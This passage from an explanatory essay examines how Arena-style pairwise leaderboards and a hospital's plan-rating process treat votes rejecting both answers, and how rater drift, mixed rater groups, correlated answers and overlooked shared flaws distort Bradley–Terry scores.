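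Arena's current rule is less clear. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, has published the ranking code for all its leaderboards, and Arena still listed this code as its ranking method on a page it updated in April 2026. The code fits a Bradley–Terry model to the recorded winner of each vote, but neither that page nor the one presenting the code explains how a vote against both models is counted. It probably still counts as a draw. If not, it is either dropped or recorded as a loss for only one of the two models. None of these options would lower both scores.

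Counting rejections as draws also distorts the ranking, because it turns votes that neither answer was good enough into evidence that the two models are about equally good. In the earlier example, raters reject both answers 19% of the time before the shared flaw is added and 82% afterwards. If each rejection counts as half a win for each side, the flaw lowers the first answer's win rate from 60% to 52% and shrinks the estimated gap between the two scores from 0.40 to 0.09, although the true gap is 0.5 in both cases.

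Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, another record of the same votes, distinguishes rejections from ties. The database covers 128,287 Arena comparisons and scores a tie as 0.5 and a "both are bad" vote as 0. But ordinary losses also score 0, so the scores don't distinguish them from rejections.

A user in the Hugging Face discussion suggested counting each "both are bad" vote as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI. This is close to Rho and Lee's method, but an AI that never loses would be rated infinitely far above the others. To prevent this, each vote for an answer would also have to count as that answer's win over the hypothetical AI, which would then represent an acceptable answer rather than a perfect one.

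### Where raters set the bar

Even if a ranking used these votes properly, voters' standards can change. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though neither model's version changed during the study. The rise remained after they controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared when they compared voters with their own earlier votes, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the whole explanation. The most likely reason is that people had grown used to better models.

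From January to August 2024, the rate at which voters rejected both answers from unchanged pairs of models rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Rising standards lowered both models' standing, as a shared flaw would, and a ranking based only on votes that picked a winner would have missed this change.

The hospital's rejection rate may therefore have risen from 20% last year to 30% this year because raters became stricter, not because the plans got worse. Chen and colleagues corrected for this drift by using other, unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in raters' harshness from votes on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The hospital could similarly mix a few old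 plans into every batch and see whether raters judge them more harshly than before.

Standards also differ between raters and tasks. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story more than in a factual answer, but they assume all raters share one threshold. Suppose half the raters are nurses, who see the hospital's plans as in the second row of the first table, and half are technicians, who see them as in the first row. The combined group rejects both plans about 50% of the time, and the better plan's fitted score is about −0.5. Technicians alone would put that plan at 1 and nurses at −2, so the combined score describes neither group. The hospital would do better to keep the groups separate, or to ask everyone the more definite question of whether a plan is better than keeping the old database.

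The formula also assumes that the random part of a rater's judgment is independent for each answer, which is least realistic for the near-identical plans that one base model tends to produce. If every plan has a score of −2, the formula predicts that raters will reject a single plan 88% of the time but a batch of ten only 42% of the time, because each plan is another chance to find one acceptable. But someone who rejects a plan because it lost the allergy warnings will reject nine copies of it too. Rho and Lee acknowledge that related answers would need a more elaborate model.

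### Flaws that raters overlook

A rater has to notice a shared flaw before rejecting both plans for it, and the flaw may be harder to notice when the plans are similar. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Arena votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If so, two plans from one base model would draw a rater's attention to their differences and away from the allergy warnings, although votes alone can't show what the voters overlooked.

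Suppose 10% of raters notice the lost warnings and judge the plans at −2 and −2.5, while the rest judge them at 1 and 0.5. The overall rejection rate is then 25%, compared with 19% if nobody notices. The hospital could dismiss that difference as the result of a few demanding raters. Collecting more votes would make the 25% estimate more precise, but the other 90% of raters still wouldn't notice the lost warnings. The movie-review experiment didn't test this problem, because its simulated raters made random errors that averaged out over many choices. If most raters don't know that nurses type allergies into the notes box, they will all err in the same direction.

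The hospital would learn more if it asked each rater who rejects both plans to write down why, and read those explanations even when only a small minority gave them. If one nurse writes that the allergy warnings will disappear, the hospital can check that before anybody signs.
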